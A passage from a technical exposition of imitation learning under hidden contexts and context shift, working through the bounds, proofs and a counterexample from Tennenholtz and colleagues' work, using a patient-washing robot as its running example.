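A cautious learner might spread its bets. Proposition 1 of Tennenholtz and colleagues concerns a learner that draws one member of Υ at random at the start of each episode, with equal probabilities, and follows it to the end. Its value is the average of the members' values. If a share α of the members are optimal, then

v(average) ≥ α · v(π_E) + (1 − α) · (the lowest value in Υ).

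A single policy equivalent to this mixture weights each member's action probabilities in a state by how often that member reaches the state. Simply averaging the probabilities generally gives a different policy.

The coin-tossing robot is an example. The two deterministic matching policies on that ward are the carer's policy, with value 0.81, and its reverse, with value 0.27. The robot's value is their average, 0.54. In the three-state example, the average is γ/2, which is also the most any learner can guarantee.

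The bound can be much lower than the true average. Suppose the example had ten equally likely contexts, with B giving the reward in five of them and C in the other five. A deterministic policy would then match the expert whenever it goes to B in exactly five contexts. There are 252 such policies, one for each way to choose five contexts out of ten. Only one is optimal, and one has a value of zero, so the bound guarantees an average of just γ/252. The true average is still γ/2, because in each context half of the 252 policies go to the rewarded state.

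So averaging protects the learner from the worst case, but the proposition doesn't guarantee a good result. The learner cannot calculate α because it doesn't know which members of Υ are optimal. It also has to find those members before it can draw from them. Tennenholtz and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the members of Υ one at a time.

### When the learner does not know the mix of contexts

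Knowing that x₁ had probability 0.7 was enough to rule out the opposite policy. But often nobody knows how common each context was in the recordings. For example, a hospital that removed personal details from its files may also have no record of how many patients of each type the carer saw.

Theorem 2 of Tennenholtz and colleagues covers this case. It assumes that the context does not affect the dynamics and that there are at least as many contexts as actions. Under these assumptions, there are two experts whose policies are each optimal for their own reward and the worst possible for the other's. With a suitable mix of contexts for each expert, the two can still produce the same averaged occupancy measure.

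The proof for two actions needs only one state. The contexts are x₀ and x₁, the actions are a₀ and a₁, and a₀ makes up a fraction q of the recorded actions.

1. Let the matching expert take a₀ in x₀ and a₁ in x₁. If x₀ has probability q in this expert's data, then a₀ appears with frequency q.
2. Let the crossing expert take a₁ in x₀ and a₀ in x₁. If x₀ has probability 1 − q in this expert's data, then x₁ has probability q, and again a₀ appears with frequency q.
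3. Let the matching expert's reward pay 1 when the action and the context have the same number, and 0 otherwise. Let the crossing expert's reward pay 1 when the numbers differ.
4. Each expert earns 1 every time under its own reward and 0 every time under the other's. This is true whatever mix of contexts the learner meets later.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the recorded sessions on the ward used a light touch, and that a nurse now enters each patient as type P or type Q. The 70 per cent could be because 70 per cent of the recorded patients were type P and type P patients like a light touch, or because only 30 per cent were type P and they like a firm one. The recordings fit both explanations equally well. A robot that acts on the wrong explanation gives every patient the wrong touch.

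With more than two actions, the proof pairs each action with its own context and has the crossing expert take the next action in the list, which is why there must be enough contexts. Tennenholtz and colleagues write out the proof for a single state, but it extends to many states if the starting state does not depend on the context either. In that case, each expert can repeat one action for the whole episode. An episode of light wipes then unfolds the same way whoever the patient is, so even the complete recordings have the same distribution under both experts.

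The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but not every expert belongs to one. If a carer uses a light touch with everyone, the recordings contain only light touches. Any other expert who could have produced them must also use a light touch with every type of patient in the data, so the learner knows what to do. The learner can go wrong when the expert treats contexts differently and the recordings don't show which context got which treatment.

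An imitation algorithm turns recordings and a model of the environment into a policy. If the recordings and the model are the same in two situations, the algorithm returns the same policy in both, or chooses between policies with the same probabilities. In the two-action case, any policy's values under the two rewards add up to 1, so the algorithm earns at most ½ in at least one of the situations. More computing, a larger neural network or more recordings of the same kind would not help, because the recordings don't include the patient's type. A single recording labelled with the type would be enough if the carer treats all patients of a type alike. For example, if the labelled recording showed a type P patient getting a light touch, the firm sessions must have been with type Q.

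## 2021: a bound for rewards that depend weakly on context

A matching policy can give every patient the wrong touch, but the reward it loses depends on how much the patients mind. If the right touch earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0.99, a robot that always picks the wrong one loses at most 0.01. Tennenholtz and colleagues proved a general version of this in an appendix to their paper.

### The theorem

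Their Definition 5 compares the true reward with a context-free reward r₀(s, a). The context-free reward error ε(x) is the largest gap between the two within context x, so that

|r(s, a, x) − r₀(s, a)| ≤ ε(x) for every state s and action a.

Theorem 6 limits what a matching policy π can lose. When the mix of contexts is the same in the data and in use, it reads

v(π) ≥ v(π_E) − 2 E[ε(x)],

where E[ε(x)] = Σ_x ρ(x) ε(x) is the average error over contexts. If the error is at most ε in every context, the loss is at most 2ε. (When the mix differs, a sum of two averages, one for each mix, replaces 2 E[ε(x)].)

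The same r₀ must be used for every context, as it is in the proof. The printed definition puts the minimum over r₀ inside the condition for each state, action and context, so a reader could choose a different r₀ each time. Choosing r₀(s, a) = r(s, a, x) would make every ε(x) zero. The theorem would then imply that matching policies never lose anything, which the three-state example refutes.

For the washing robot, a good r₀ assigns 0.7 to a light wipe, halfway between the two patients' rewards of 1 and 0.4, and 0.5 to a firm wipe, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8. Each value is off by 0.3 for either kind of patient, so a matching policy loses at most 0.6. The robot that gives every patient the wrong touch loses 0.81 − 0.27 = 0.54.

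### The proof

1. Write the loss as a difference of two values:

   v(π_E) − v(π) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_{s,a} [d_E(s, a | x) − d(s, a | x)] r(s, a, x).

2. Add and subtract r₀, which means replacing r(s, a, x) by r₀(s, a) + [r(s, a, x) − r₀(s, a)]. The loss becomes M + R_E − R, where

   M = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_{s,a} [d_E(s, a | x) − d(s, a | x)] r₀(s, a),

   R_E = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_{s,a} d_E(s, a | x) [r(s, a, x) − r₀(s, a)],

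   and R is the same as R_E with the learner's occupancy d in place of d_E.

3. In M, the reward r₀ does not depend on x, so the sum over contexts can come first. It turns the two occupancy measures into their averages:

   M = Σ_{s,a} [d_E(s, a) − d(s, a)] r₀(s, a).

   The averages are equal for a matching policy, so M = 0.

4. Within a context, the entries d_E(s, a | x) add up to one. The inner sum in R_E is therefore an average of gaps that all lie between −ε(x) and ε(x), and R_E itself lies between −E[ε(x)] and E[ε(x)]. The same is true of R.

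5. The loss is R_E − R, which is at most 2 E[ε(x)].

This is the same argument that bounded the loss from missing features, except that it sums over contexts, r₀ replaces the weighted sum, and r − r₀ replaces the residual. The expert need not be optimal, and the dynamics can vary with context. The argument also covers stochastic policies, although Tennenholtz and colleagues state the theorem only for the deterministic policies in Υ.

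Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, prove the last step in a more general form. Suppose switching between two reward functions changes the value of each of two policies by at most U. If the first policy does at least as well as the second under one reward, it does at most 2U worse under the other. So a learner that did at least as well as the expert under r₀ would lose at most 2ε, even without matching the expert. But the learner doesn't know r₀. Matching the expert makes the two tie under every possible r₀, so, as with missing features, the r₀ with the smallest error gives the best bound.

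### Choosing the context-free reward

To make the worst error over all contexts as small as possible, take each pair of state and action separately. List the rewards it earns in the different contexts and set r₀ to the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. The error is then half the spread, and no other number does better. The error for the whole problem comes from the pair with the widest spread:

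ε = ½ · max over s, a of [ max_x r(s, a, x) − min_x r(s, a, x) ].

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ε is at most ½ and the bound 2ε at most 1.

The midpoint may be a reward that nobody has, just as no patient on the ward gives 0.7 for a light wipe. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the same in a related problem, where several reward functions fit the data equally well and a program has to output one. The safest output is the centre of the smallest ball containing all the candidates (the Chebyshev centre), which need not be a candidate itself. They call this counterintuitive because other research on learning rewards has aimed to recover one of the candidates.

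The midpoint is often a poor choice when some contexts are rare. Suppose 95 per cent of patients share one reward and the other 5 per cent have rewards that differ from it by up to 1. The theorem only needs the average error to be small, so it can be better to fit the majority exactly:

| Choice of r₀ | Error for the 95% | Error for the 5% | Average error | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
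| Midpoint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The majority's reward | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

With just two reward functions whose largest difference is Δ, the two errors must add up to at least Δ for any r₀. The smallest average error is therefore Δ times the probability of the rarer reward function. With more than two, a linear program finds the best r₀ by choosing r₀(s, a) and ε(x) to minimise Σ_x ρ(x) ε(x), subject to every gap in context x lying between −ε(x) and ε(x). Standard software solves such problems quickly, but the rewards must be known.

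### A small average loss can be a total loss for a few

Suppose a carer washes twenty patients on a ward equally often. Nineteen want a light touch and one wants a firm one. The context is now the patient. The right touch earns 1 and the wrong touch earns 0, and we omit the reaching step to keep the numbers simple. If r₀ is the majority's reward, the average error is 1/20, so a matching policy loses at most 0.1.

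The carer washes nineteen patients lightly and one firmly. A deterministic policy matches the carer if it also gives exactly one patient the firm touch. There are twenty such policies, and only one is right. Under each of the other nineteen, eighteen patients are content, so the value is 0.9 and the loss exactly 0.1, but the patient who wants a firm touch is always washed lightly, and a patient who wants a light touch is washed firmly.

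If the expert is optimal, the theorem also bounds the loss within a single context. Tennenholtz and colleagues show, in a lemma for another result, that an optimal policy which sees the context is optimal in every context that occurs. The learner therefore cannot make up for a loss in one context by beating the expert in another, and its loss within context x is at most 2 E[ε(x)] / ρ(x). This bound is 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.105, for the nineteen patients taken together, and 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 for the twentieth, which exceeds the maximum possible loss.

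Averaging affects minorities this way in other kinds of learning too. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but badly harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

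### Where the bound is exact

The 2 in this bound cannot be made smaller. Consider one state, two equally likely contexts and two actions. The right action differs between the contexts. It earns ½ + ε, and the wrong one earns ½ − ε. The best context-free reward is ½ for both actions, and its error is ε everywhere. The expert always takes the right action, so its value is ½ + ε. The mirrored policy, which always takes the wrong action, matches the expert because both use each action half the time. Its value is ½ − ε, which is 2ε less than the expert's.

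Tossing a coin would limit the loss to ε no matter which action suits which context, and as in the three-state example, no policy can guarantee a smaller loss. This follows the general rule Lazzati and Metelli recommend, which is to choose the option with the smallest loss under the worst reward that fits the data.

In the three-state example ε is ½, so the bound is 1 and rules nothing out. The opposite policy loses γ, which is almost all of the reward. If the wrong state earns 0.9 instead of 0, ε falls to 0.05 and the bound to 0.1. The opposite policy still goes to the wrong state in every episode but loses only 0.1γ, because a small ε limits the loss from each mistake without reducing the number of mistakes.

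Some of the remaining gap between the bound and the true loss comes from using the largest error over all states and actions, however seldom anyone visits them. The recordings show how often the expert visits each pair, and this information gives a second bound. Whatever the expert earns at a pair (s, a) is at most d_E(s, a) times the highest reward that any context gives there. A matching learner visits the pair equally often, so it earns at least d_E(s, a) times the lowest. Adding up the differences gives

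v(π_E) − v(π) ≤ Σ_{s,a} d_E(s, a) · [ max_x r(s, a, x) − min_x r(s, a, x) ].

For the washing robot, this bound is 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.54, the exact loss of the robot that gives everyone the wrong touch. For the original three-state example it is γ, which is also the exact loss. On the ward with twenty patients it is useless, because each touch earns 1 from some patients and 0 from others, so the sum is 1. Both bounds are valid, so the smaller one applies.

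### Where the bound is too pessimistic

Some differences between patients increase ε without increasing the learner's loss. Suppose half the patients are in pain and give a reward of only 0.25 for the right touch and 0.15 for the wrong one. The others give 0.85 and 0.75. The two groups also want opposite touches, so one touch earns 0.25 from the first group and 0.75 from the second, while the other earns 0.15 and 0.85. The second touch has the wider spread, 0.7, so the bound is 0.7. But a robot that always picks the wrong touch loses only 0.1 with either group.

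The second group's rewards contain a bonus of 0.6 that every policy collects. In general, if a context adds a bonus b(x) to the reward of every state and action, each policy gains b(x) in that context and the difference between any two policies stays the same. The proof allows for this. It still works if ε(x) is the largest value of

|r(s, a, x) − r₀(s, a) − b(x)|,

because the terms with b(x) cancel when one value is subtracted from the other. In the example, removing the 0.6 leaves rewards of 0.25 and 0.15 for one touch and 0.15 and 0.25 for the other. The error is now 0.05 and the bound 0.1, which is exact.

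Potential shaping, a more general change to the reward, is equally harmless. It assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a patient might reward the robot for coming closer and withdraw the reward when it moves away. The Φ terms cancel except at the starting state, so under any policy the raw discounted sum changes by minus the average of Φ over starting states, a result given by Skalse and colleagues. Each context can have its own Φ, since the learner's policy does not influence where an episode starts. The constant bonus is the special case Φ = −b(x)/(1 − γ).

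Differences in how strongly patients feel also cause no loss if the expert is optimal. Suppose one group of patients gives 1 for a light wipe and 0.2 for a firm one, while a more reserved group gives 0.5 and 0.1. The spread for light wipes makes the bound 0.5, but the true loss is zero because both groups prefer a light wipe. More generally, suppose the reward in each context is a positive multiple of one reward r₀. An expert that is optimal for the true reward is then optimal for r₀ in every context, so the learner cannot do better under r₀ in any of them. Since a matching learner earns the same as the expert under r₀ on average, it must earn the same in each context that occurs, under r₀ and hence under the true reward.

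Skalse and colleagues criticise plain distances between reward functions for similar reasons. A reward and its double can be far apart although they rank all policies alike, and two tiny rewards with opposite signs can be close together although they rank policies in opposite orders. Their STARC metrics remove potential shaping and differences of scale before comparing rewards. But scale matters for the loss of a matching policy. When two contexts have opposite rewards, the loss is proportional to the size of those rewards, so matching is safe if they are tiny.

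### When the match is imperfect

No learner matches the expert exactly. Let τ now stand for the total variation distance between the two averaged occupancy measures,

τ = ½ Σ_{s,a} |d_E(s, a) − d(s, a)|.

Of the three parts of the proof, only M changes. It is the learner's loss under r₀, and τ is the most that a learner can lose under any context-free reward between 0 and 1. (The best r₀ never needs to leave that range, since the true rewards lie within it.) Hence

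v(π_E) − v(π) ≤ 2 E[ε(x)] + τ.

The learner can estimate τ by training a function g, with values between −½ and ½, to maximize the difference between its averages under the two occupancy measures. The largest possible difference is τ. Tennenholtz and colleagues use this form of the distance in their algorithm for finding the matching policies.

Generative adversarial imitation learning reduces a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence D. For rewards between −R and R, *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) bounds the difference in the raw discounted sum by 2√2 · R/(1 − γ) · √D. For rewards between 0 and 1, the constant halves, and using the scaled version of value removes the factor 1/(1 − γ), so the bound becomes √(2D). Because of the square root, the learner must reduce D to 0.0002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 0.02 from this source. The largest possible value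 of D is about 0.69.

Behavioural cloning has a weaker guarantee. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows that the cloned policy's loss in the raw sum of discounted rewards can grow with 1/(1 − γ)², compared with 1/(1 − γ) for the adversarial method. Small errors lead the learner into states where it makes more errors. When the sum is scaled by 1 − γ, an average error of 0.001 per action can still lead to a loss of 0.1 if γ is 0.99.

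Both terms of the bound can be estimated for an example. Suppose nine patients in ten share one reward and the tenth patient's reward differs from it by at most 0.3, so the average error is at most 0.03. The distance τ has two sources: the difference between the recordings and the expert's true occupancy measure, and the difference between the learner and the recordings. With m complete recordings and k state-action pairs, the expected distance from the first source is at most ½√(k/m). The washing task has three pairs, so with 1,875 recordings this is at most 0.02. Suppose the second source, the training error, also contributes 0.02.

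| Source of loss | Most it can cost | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' rewards differ | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 | Information about the patients |
| Limited recordings | 0.02 | More recordings |
| Imperfect training | 0.02 | More practice in the environment |
| Total | 0.10 | |

If the carer's value is 0.85, the robot's is at least 0.75. Halving the second entry would take four times as many recordings, and the first entry would stay at 0.06 even with unlimited recordings.

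### Can anyone know how large ε is?

The budget assumed that someone knew how much the patients' rewards differ. The recordings do not contain rewards, and they are consistent with almost any size of difference. In the example with rewards of ½ + ε and ½ − ε, the expert takes each action half the time whether ε is 0.001 or 0.5. If ε is zero, both actions are equally good, and the expert might still alternate between them. Data from people's own comparisons can also fail to show how much their rewards differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) constructs groups of users with conflicting tastes whose pooled comparisons have the same distribution as those of indifferent users.

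Recording the context alongside an optimal expert's actions would show which touch each patient prefers, but not by how much, since a reward and a tenth of that reward have the same optimal policy. An expert whose objective includes a bonus for randomness reveals more, because it makes mistakes less often when they lose more reward. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a potential for each state, if the dynamics and the discount factor are known. Potentials do not matter here, so recordings of this expert that include the context would be enough to compute a useful ε.

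The answer would then depend on the assumption about how the expert randomises. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every simple model of how people turn preferences into actions is wrong to some degree. They cite experiments by other researchers in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward. A tired or hurried carer might also vary the touch for reasons unrelated to the patient, and a program that treated this variation as deliberate would get ε wrong.

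Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to estimating ε from unlabelled recordings. In their example, doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, a quarter of the total, and treatment B to the rest, but the data omit blood pressure. A standard method would infer that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time. Benac and colleagues instead trust the doctors and look for the smallest change to the reward that would make their choices optimal. Their method has two phases:

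1. Fit one reward function to all the recordings, as if nothing were missing. This plays the part of r₀.
2. Freeze it, and give each episode its own correction to the reward. Make the corrections as small as possible in total while still explaining the recorded actions to a chosen accuracy.

They tested the method on simulated navigation and cancer treatment and on intensive care records. The corrections grew in proportion to the missing information, but missing details that did not matter to the decision had little effect on them.

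The size of a correction is meaningful only if its scale is fixed. Benac and colleagues show that if the model can multiply the correction by any factor, the correction can shrink towards zero without changing the reward. They therefore add the correction directly to the reward and hold constant a parameter that sets how random the expert is. Their method also finds the minimum missing information that could explain the behaviour, whereas the theorem requires a maximum. In the blood-pressure example, the recordings suggest that a quarter of patients need the other treatment. If the two groups' rewards differ by at most Δ, the bound on the loss is 2 × 0.25 × Δ = 0.5Δ. The doctors would make the same choices whether Δ were 0.1, which limits the loss to 0.05, or 1, which limits it only to 0.5.

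An upper limit on ε therefore has to come from outside the demonstrations. Sometimes the designers can supply one. For example, the simulated patients' preference weights stay within ten per cent of the standard ones by default, so if r₀ uses the standard weights, the preference part of the reward is wrong by at most a tenth of the total penalty for discomfort. A real hospital has no such settings and would probably have to ask its patients.

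If patients rate each touch on a numerical scale, ordinary regression recovers the average rating, which can serve as r₀, and the spread of ratings around it indicates the error. Comparisons ("was this wash better than the last?") are easier to give but less informative. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a method that estimates a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score, then computes how much of the variation in scores the options explain. A low share suggests that something hidden influences the answers. They tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and it detected the mixture without being told which each rater had judged.

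Several answers from one person are more useful than the same number from different people. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a proof that a population's average utility cannot be recovered when each user makes only one comparison, and describes a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Economists face a similar problem with shoppers, and *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (2025) uses repeated purchases by the same person at different prices. It assumes that each person's tastes stay fixed, and notes that changing tastes could hide some of the differences between people. This assumption may not hold for patients, whose tolerance for a firm touch may well change during an illness.

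Even with good ratings, estimating ε requires a judgement about how patients use the scale. If a patient rates everything highly, the constant bonus cancels out in the comparison. But suppose one patient rates the right touch 0.6 and the wrong touch 0.4, while another rates them 1 and 0. The first may care less about the touch or may just avoid the ends of the scale, and ε depends on which is true.

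## 2021: when the mix of contexts changes between data and use

A robot trained on one ward may work on another. Suppose half the patients in the carer's recordings wanted a light touch, but 80 per cent of the robot's own patients do. The carer would wash more people lightly. A robot that matches the recordings has to use a light touch half the time whatever its patients want, so at least 30 per cent of its patients will get a firm wash when they wanted a light one. With the rewards used earlier, the best policy that matches the recordings earns 0.648 on the new ward and the worst earns 0.432, while the carer's policy would earn 0.864.

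The expert data come from contexts with distribution ρ_e, the learned policy is used in contexts with distribution ρ_o, and v_ρ(π) is the value of a policy π when contexts come from ρ. Under context shift, ρ_e and ρ_o differ, but within each context an action still has the same effects and earns the same reward. In real deployments, more than the mix of contexts can change. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of changes in road conditions, sensor calibration and hospital protocols, which can alter a hidden process or how sensors measure it even when the expert still decides in the same way.

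Tennenholtz and colleagues released their paper as a preprint in 2021, presented it at a NeurIPS workshop that year as *Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, and published it at the ICLR conference in 2022. The abstracts make the same claims in slightly different words. The theorems, proofs and experiments below come from the preprint, and the conference version may state some of them differently.

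### Two theorems and a gap in their proofs

Under context shift, a policy π is a matching policy if its occupancy measure, averaged over ρ_o, equals that of the expert's policy π*, averaged over ρ_e.

Theorem 3 assumes that the reward does not depend on the context and that every context the learner meets in use also occurs behind the data. It concludes that every matching policy is optimal in use. The dynamics may vary with the context, and the mix may change by any amount. Theorem 6 lets the reward vary, with error ε(x) in context x, and concludes that

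v_ρo(π) ≥ v_ρo(π*) − E_ρe[ε(x)] − E_ρo[ε(x)].

With no error in any context this reduces to Theorem 3, so a counterexample to Theorem 3 refutes both.

The proof of Theorem 3 goes as follows:

1. The reward is the same in every context, so the learner's value in use depends only on its averaged occupancy measure: v_ρo(π) = Σ d_ρo(s, a) r(s, a).
2. That measure equals the expert's in the data, so v_ρo(π) = v_ρe(π*).
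3. The expert is optimal, so v_ρe(π*) is the highest value that any policy can reach under ρ_e.
4. Therefore π is optimal under ρ_e. A policy that is optimal under ρ_e is optimal in every context that occurs there, and so it is optimal under ρ_o as well.

Step 4 does not follow. The learner's policy would need a high value under ρ_e to be optimal under ρ_e, but steps 1 to 3 calculate its value under ρ_o. They show that the learner earns as much on the new ward as the expert did on the old one. If the new patients are easier to care for, the expert would have earned more there.

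The proof of Theorem 6 makes the same comparison. It correctly bounds v_ρe(π*) − v_ρo(π), the expert's value on the recorded mix minus the learner's value on the new mix. But the imitation gap in use is v_ρo(π*) − v_ρo(π), which can be larger.

### A counterexample

This example reuses the three states of the earlier one, in which the agent starts in A, moves to B or C and stays there. State B now gives a reward of 1 at every step in every context, and the other states give none. There are four contexts. In context 1 both actions lead to C, and in the other three the agent can choose between B and C.

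| Context | Where the agent can go | Share in the data | Share in use | Expert's action | Learner's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C only | 1/2 | 1/4 | C | C |
| 2 | B or C | 1/6 | 1/4 | B | B |
| 3 | B or C | 1/6 | 1/4 | B | B |
| 4 | B or C | 1/6 | 1/4 | B | C |

The expert is optimal because it reaches B whenever possible. In the data, it takes the B action in 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2 of episodes and ends up in B each time. In use, the learner takes the B action in 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 of episodes and also ends up in B each time. The two averaged occupancy measures agree in every entry, so the learner's policy is a matching policy.

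The learner's policy earns γ/2 in use. The expert's policy would reach B in three contexts out of four and earn 3γ/4. The reward is the same in every context, so ε is zero, and every context that occurs in use also occurs in the data. Both theorems therefore imply no loss, but the learner loses γ/4. Step 4 of the proof requires the learner's policy to earn γ/2 under the old mix, but it would earn only γ/3.

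In a care setting, context 1 might be a patient whose arm is too stiff for anyone to wash safely. Half the recorded patients were like this, so the carer completed the wash in half the sessions. Only a quarter of the patients on the robot's ward are this stiff, but a robot that matches the recordings still completes the wash in half its sessions, so it fails to wash a third of the patients it could have washed safely.

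No other matching policy does better, because the reward depends only on how often the agent is in B, and every matching policy keeps that frequency at the recorded level. Choosing at random among the matching policies, which gave some protection when the rewards were unknown, does not help here. During use, the expert's own policy would bring the agent to B in three quarters of the episodes, so it would not match the recorded frequency.

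If the two mixes are reversed, the recordings show the expert reaching B in three quarters of the episodes, but the learner can reach B in only half of its episodes, because the rest are in context 1. No policy can match the expert's rate. The closest the learner can come is to go to B whenever it can, which is the right thing to do. So in this example imitation works worse when the learner's cases are easier than the expert's were.

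### The corrected bound

Adding and subtracting v_ρe(π*) splits the imitation gap into the part that the proof of Theorem 6 bounds and a part that it omits:

v_ρo(π*) − v_ρo(π) ≤ E_ρe[ε(x)] + E_ρo[ε(x)] + [ v_ρo(π*) − v_ρe(π*) ].

The added term is the change in the expert's own value when the mix changes. Without shift it is zero and the earlier 2 E[ε(x)] returns. Written out over contexts, it is

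Σ_x (ρ_o(x) − ρ_e(x)) v(π* | x).

The expert's value in each context lies between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most the total variation distance between the two mixes, ½ Σ_x |ρ_o(x) − ρ_e(x)|. In the counterexample, that distance is ½ (1/4 + 3 × 1/12) = 1/4. The added term is 3γ/4 − γ/2 = γ/4, which is the whole loss. A learner that matches only to within τ adds τ, as before.

If the expert does almost equally well in every context, even a large shift adds little to the bound. The added term is at most the total variation distance times the difference between the expert's highest and lowest values across contexts. The carer earns 0.9 with patients who want a light touch and 0.72 with the rest, so moving from 50 to 80 per cent light-touch patients adds 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.054 to the bound of 0.6. The robot's actual loss on the new ward can reach 0.432. Most of that loss comes from the difference in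 rewards, which the ε terms already cover.

The correction also shows when Theorem 3 holds. Suppose neither the dynamics nor the starting state depends on the context. If the reward doesn't either, every context is the same problem with the same best value, so the added term is zero and every matching policy is optimal. If the reward does vary, as in a ward whose patients differ only in their preferences, the best value in context x is within ε(x) of the best value under r₀. The added term is then at most E_ρe[ε(x)] + E_ρo[ε(x)], and the whole loss is at most twice what Theorem 6 allows.

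If the learner knew the old mix, it could rule out the wrong policy in the counterexample. It sees the contexts in use, so it could weight each practice episode by ρ_e(x)/ρ_o(x) and compare the weighted totals with the recordings, as if it had practised on the old ward. Here the weights are 2 for context 1 and 2/3 for each of the others. The policy that goes to B only in contexts 2 and 3 then reaches B with a weighted frequency of 1/3 instead of the recorded 1/2, so only the expert's choices match the recordings. A hospital would need to know how common each type of patient was in the recordings, but not which recording shows which type, provided that every type still occurs on the new ward.

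Observing an expert on the new ward would also help, even without a record of the expert's actions. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a learner that has full demonstrations from one environment but only the states an expert visits in the other. It proposes a policy that stops acting when its training data no longer support a confident prediction. In the counterexample, unfamiliarity would not make the learner stop, because it takes only familiar actions in familiar states. But state recordings from the new ward would show the expert in B in three quarters of episodes, and a learner that matched this figure would have to go to B whenever it could.

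### Limiting how far the mix can move

Often nobody knows the old mix, but it may be reasonable to assume that it was not very different. Tennenholtz and colleagues express this assumption in terms of odds. The odds of a context with probability p are p/(1 − p). For every context behind the data, they require

1/Γ ≤ (odds in use) / (odds in the data) ≤ Γ

for some number Γ of at least 1. If Γ is 1, the mix has not changed. If a type of patient goes from half the ward to two thirds, its odds go from 1 to 2, so Γ must be at least 2. A type that goes from 1 to 2 per cent of the ward needs slightly more than 2.

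Theorem 5 states that the expert's policy then belongs to the set of deterministic policies that satisfy

|d_ρo(s, a) − d*_ρe(s, a)| ≤ Γ − 1 for every state s and action a,

where d_ρo is the policy's averaged occupancy measure in use and d*_ρe is the expert's in the data. (The printed definition has "less than", which would leave the set empty when Γ is 1.) A learner that searched this larger set would at least not exclude the right answer, as exact matching did in the counterexample. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest collecting members by adding random noise of up to Γ − 1 to the expert's occupancy measure, running their search a limited number of times and choosing a robust policy from the results. The theorem does not limit how bad the other members can be.

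The theorem provides no information when Γ is 2 or more. Entries of an occupancy measure lie between 0 and 1, so no two of them can differ by more than 1, and every deterministic policy is in the set. This includes the counterexample, where the odds of context 1 fall from 1 to 1/3, so Γ is 3.

On the washing ward the condition becomes useless even sooner. The carer's averaged entry for light wipes is 0.45 and a robot's can be anything from 0 to 0.9, so the condition excludes no robot when Γ is 1.45. In a large environment most entries are tiny, so a tolerance of 0.01 on each restricts only the few state-action pairs that the expert visits often.

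The same assumption gives a tighter limit. Each context keeps at least 1/Γ of its old probability, so the total variation distance between the two mixes is at most 1 − 1/Γ. The same limit applies to the distance between the expert's two averaged occupancy measures. At Γ = 2 it is 0.5 for all the entries together, whereas Theorem 5 allows a difference of 1 in each single entry. The added term in the corrected bound is also at most 1 − 1/Γ, so at Γ = 1.1 the shift adds at most about 0.09 to the loss.

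Context shift also affects attempts to infer the missing context from each recording. Suppose some patients have a tremor and others don't, and that during practice a certain arm movement indicates a tremor with odds of 19 to 1. If the odds of a tremor are half as high among the recorded patients as during practice, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9.5 to 1 for the same movement. Strong evidence from the dynamics therefore remains useful after a moderate shift.

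### Imitation under shift in two simulations

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested Theorem 3 in the grid of four rooms described earlier, where the agent must reach a goal and avoid a mine. They trained an expert that saw the whole layout and recorded its behaviour without the positions of the walls. Their imitation algorithm learned from these recordings while seeing the walls in its own environment. Those walls came from the same distribution as in the data in one condition and from a different distribution in the other. The distribution of goals and mines stayed the same.

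Over five runs per condition, the learner did about equally well with and without the shift. Tennenholtz and colleagues present this as demonstrating Theorem 3. Since the theorem is false in general, the corrected bound explains the result better. If an expert can reach the goal about as quickly with either set of walls, its value hardly changes and the added term is small. A harder test would include layouts in which walls seal off the goal. If many recorded episodes had such layouts, the data would contain few arrivals at the goal, and a learner that matched the data could fail to go to some goals that were reachable.

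The other test changed the distribution of preferences. It used RecSim, a simulator of people using a recommender system. At each step the system shows a user a list of ten documents, and the user's choice depends on the documents and on hidden traits such as interests and personality. Each simulated user had 20 such traits. The data were 100 recordings of an optimal policy that had access to all 20.

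In the data, each feature i, numbered from 0 to 19, was drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters α_i and 4. Because α_i rose evenly from 1.5 to 10, the average value rose from about 0.27 for the first feature to 0.71 for the last. A shift parameter β, between 0 and 1, set the distribution of features among the users the learner met. At β = 0, this distribution was the same as in the data. At β = 0.5, every feature averaged about 0.59. At β = 1, the order was reversed, so the first feature averaged 0.71 and the last 0.27.

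Without shift, the learner achieved an optimal score. Its performance fell as β increased, and at β = 1 it ended with what Tennenholtz and colleagues call a catastrophic policy. The policy still looked optimal by the learner's own measure of success, so a developer could not have detected the failure from the training results alone.

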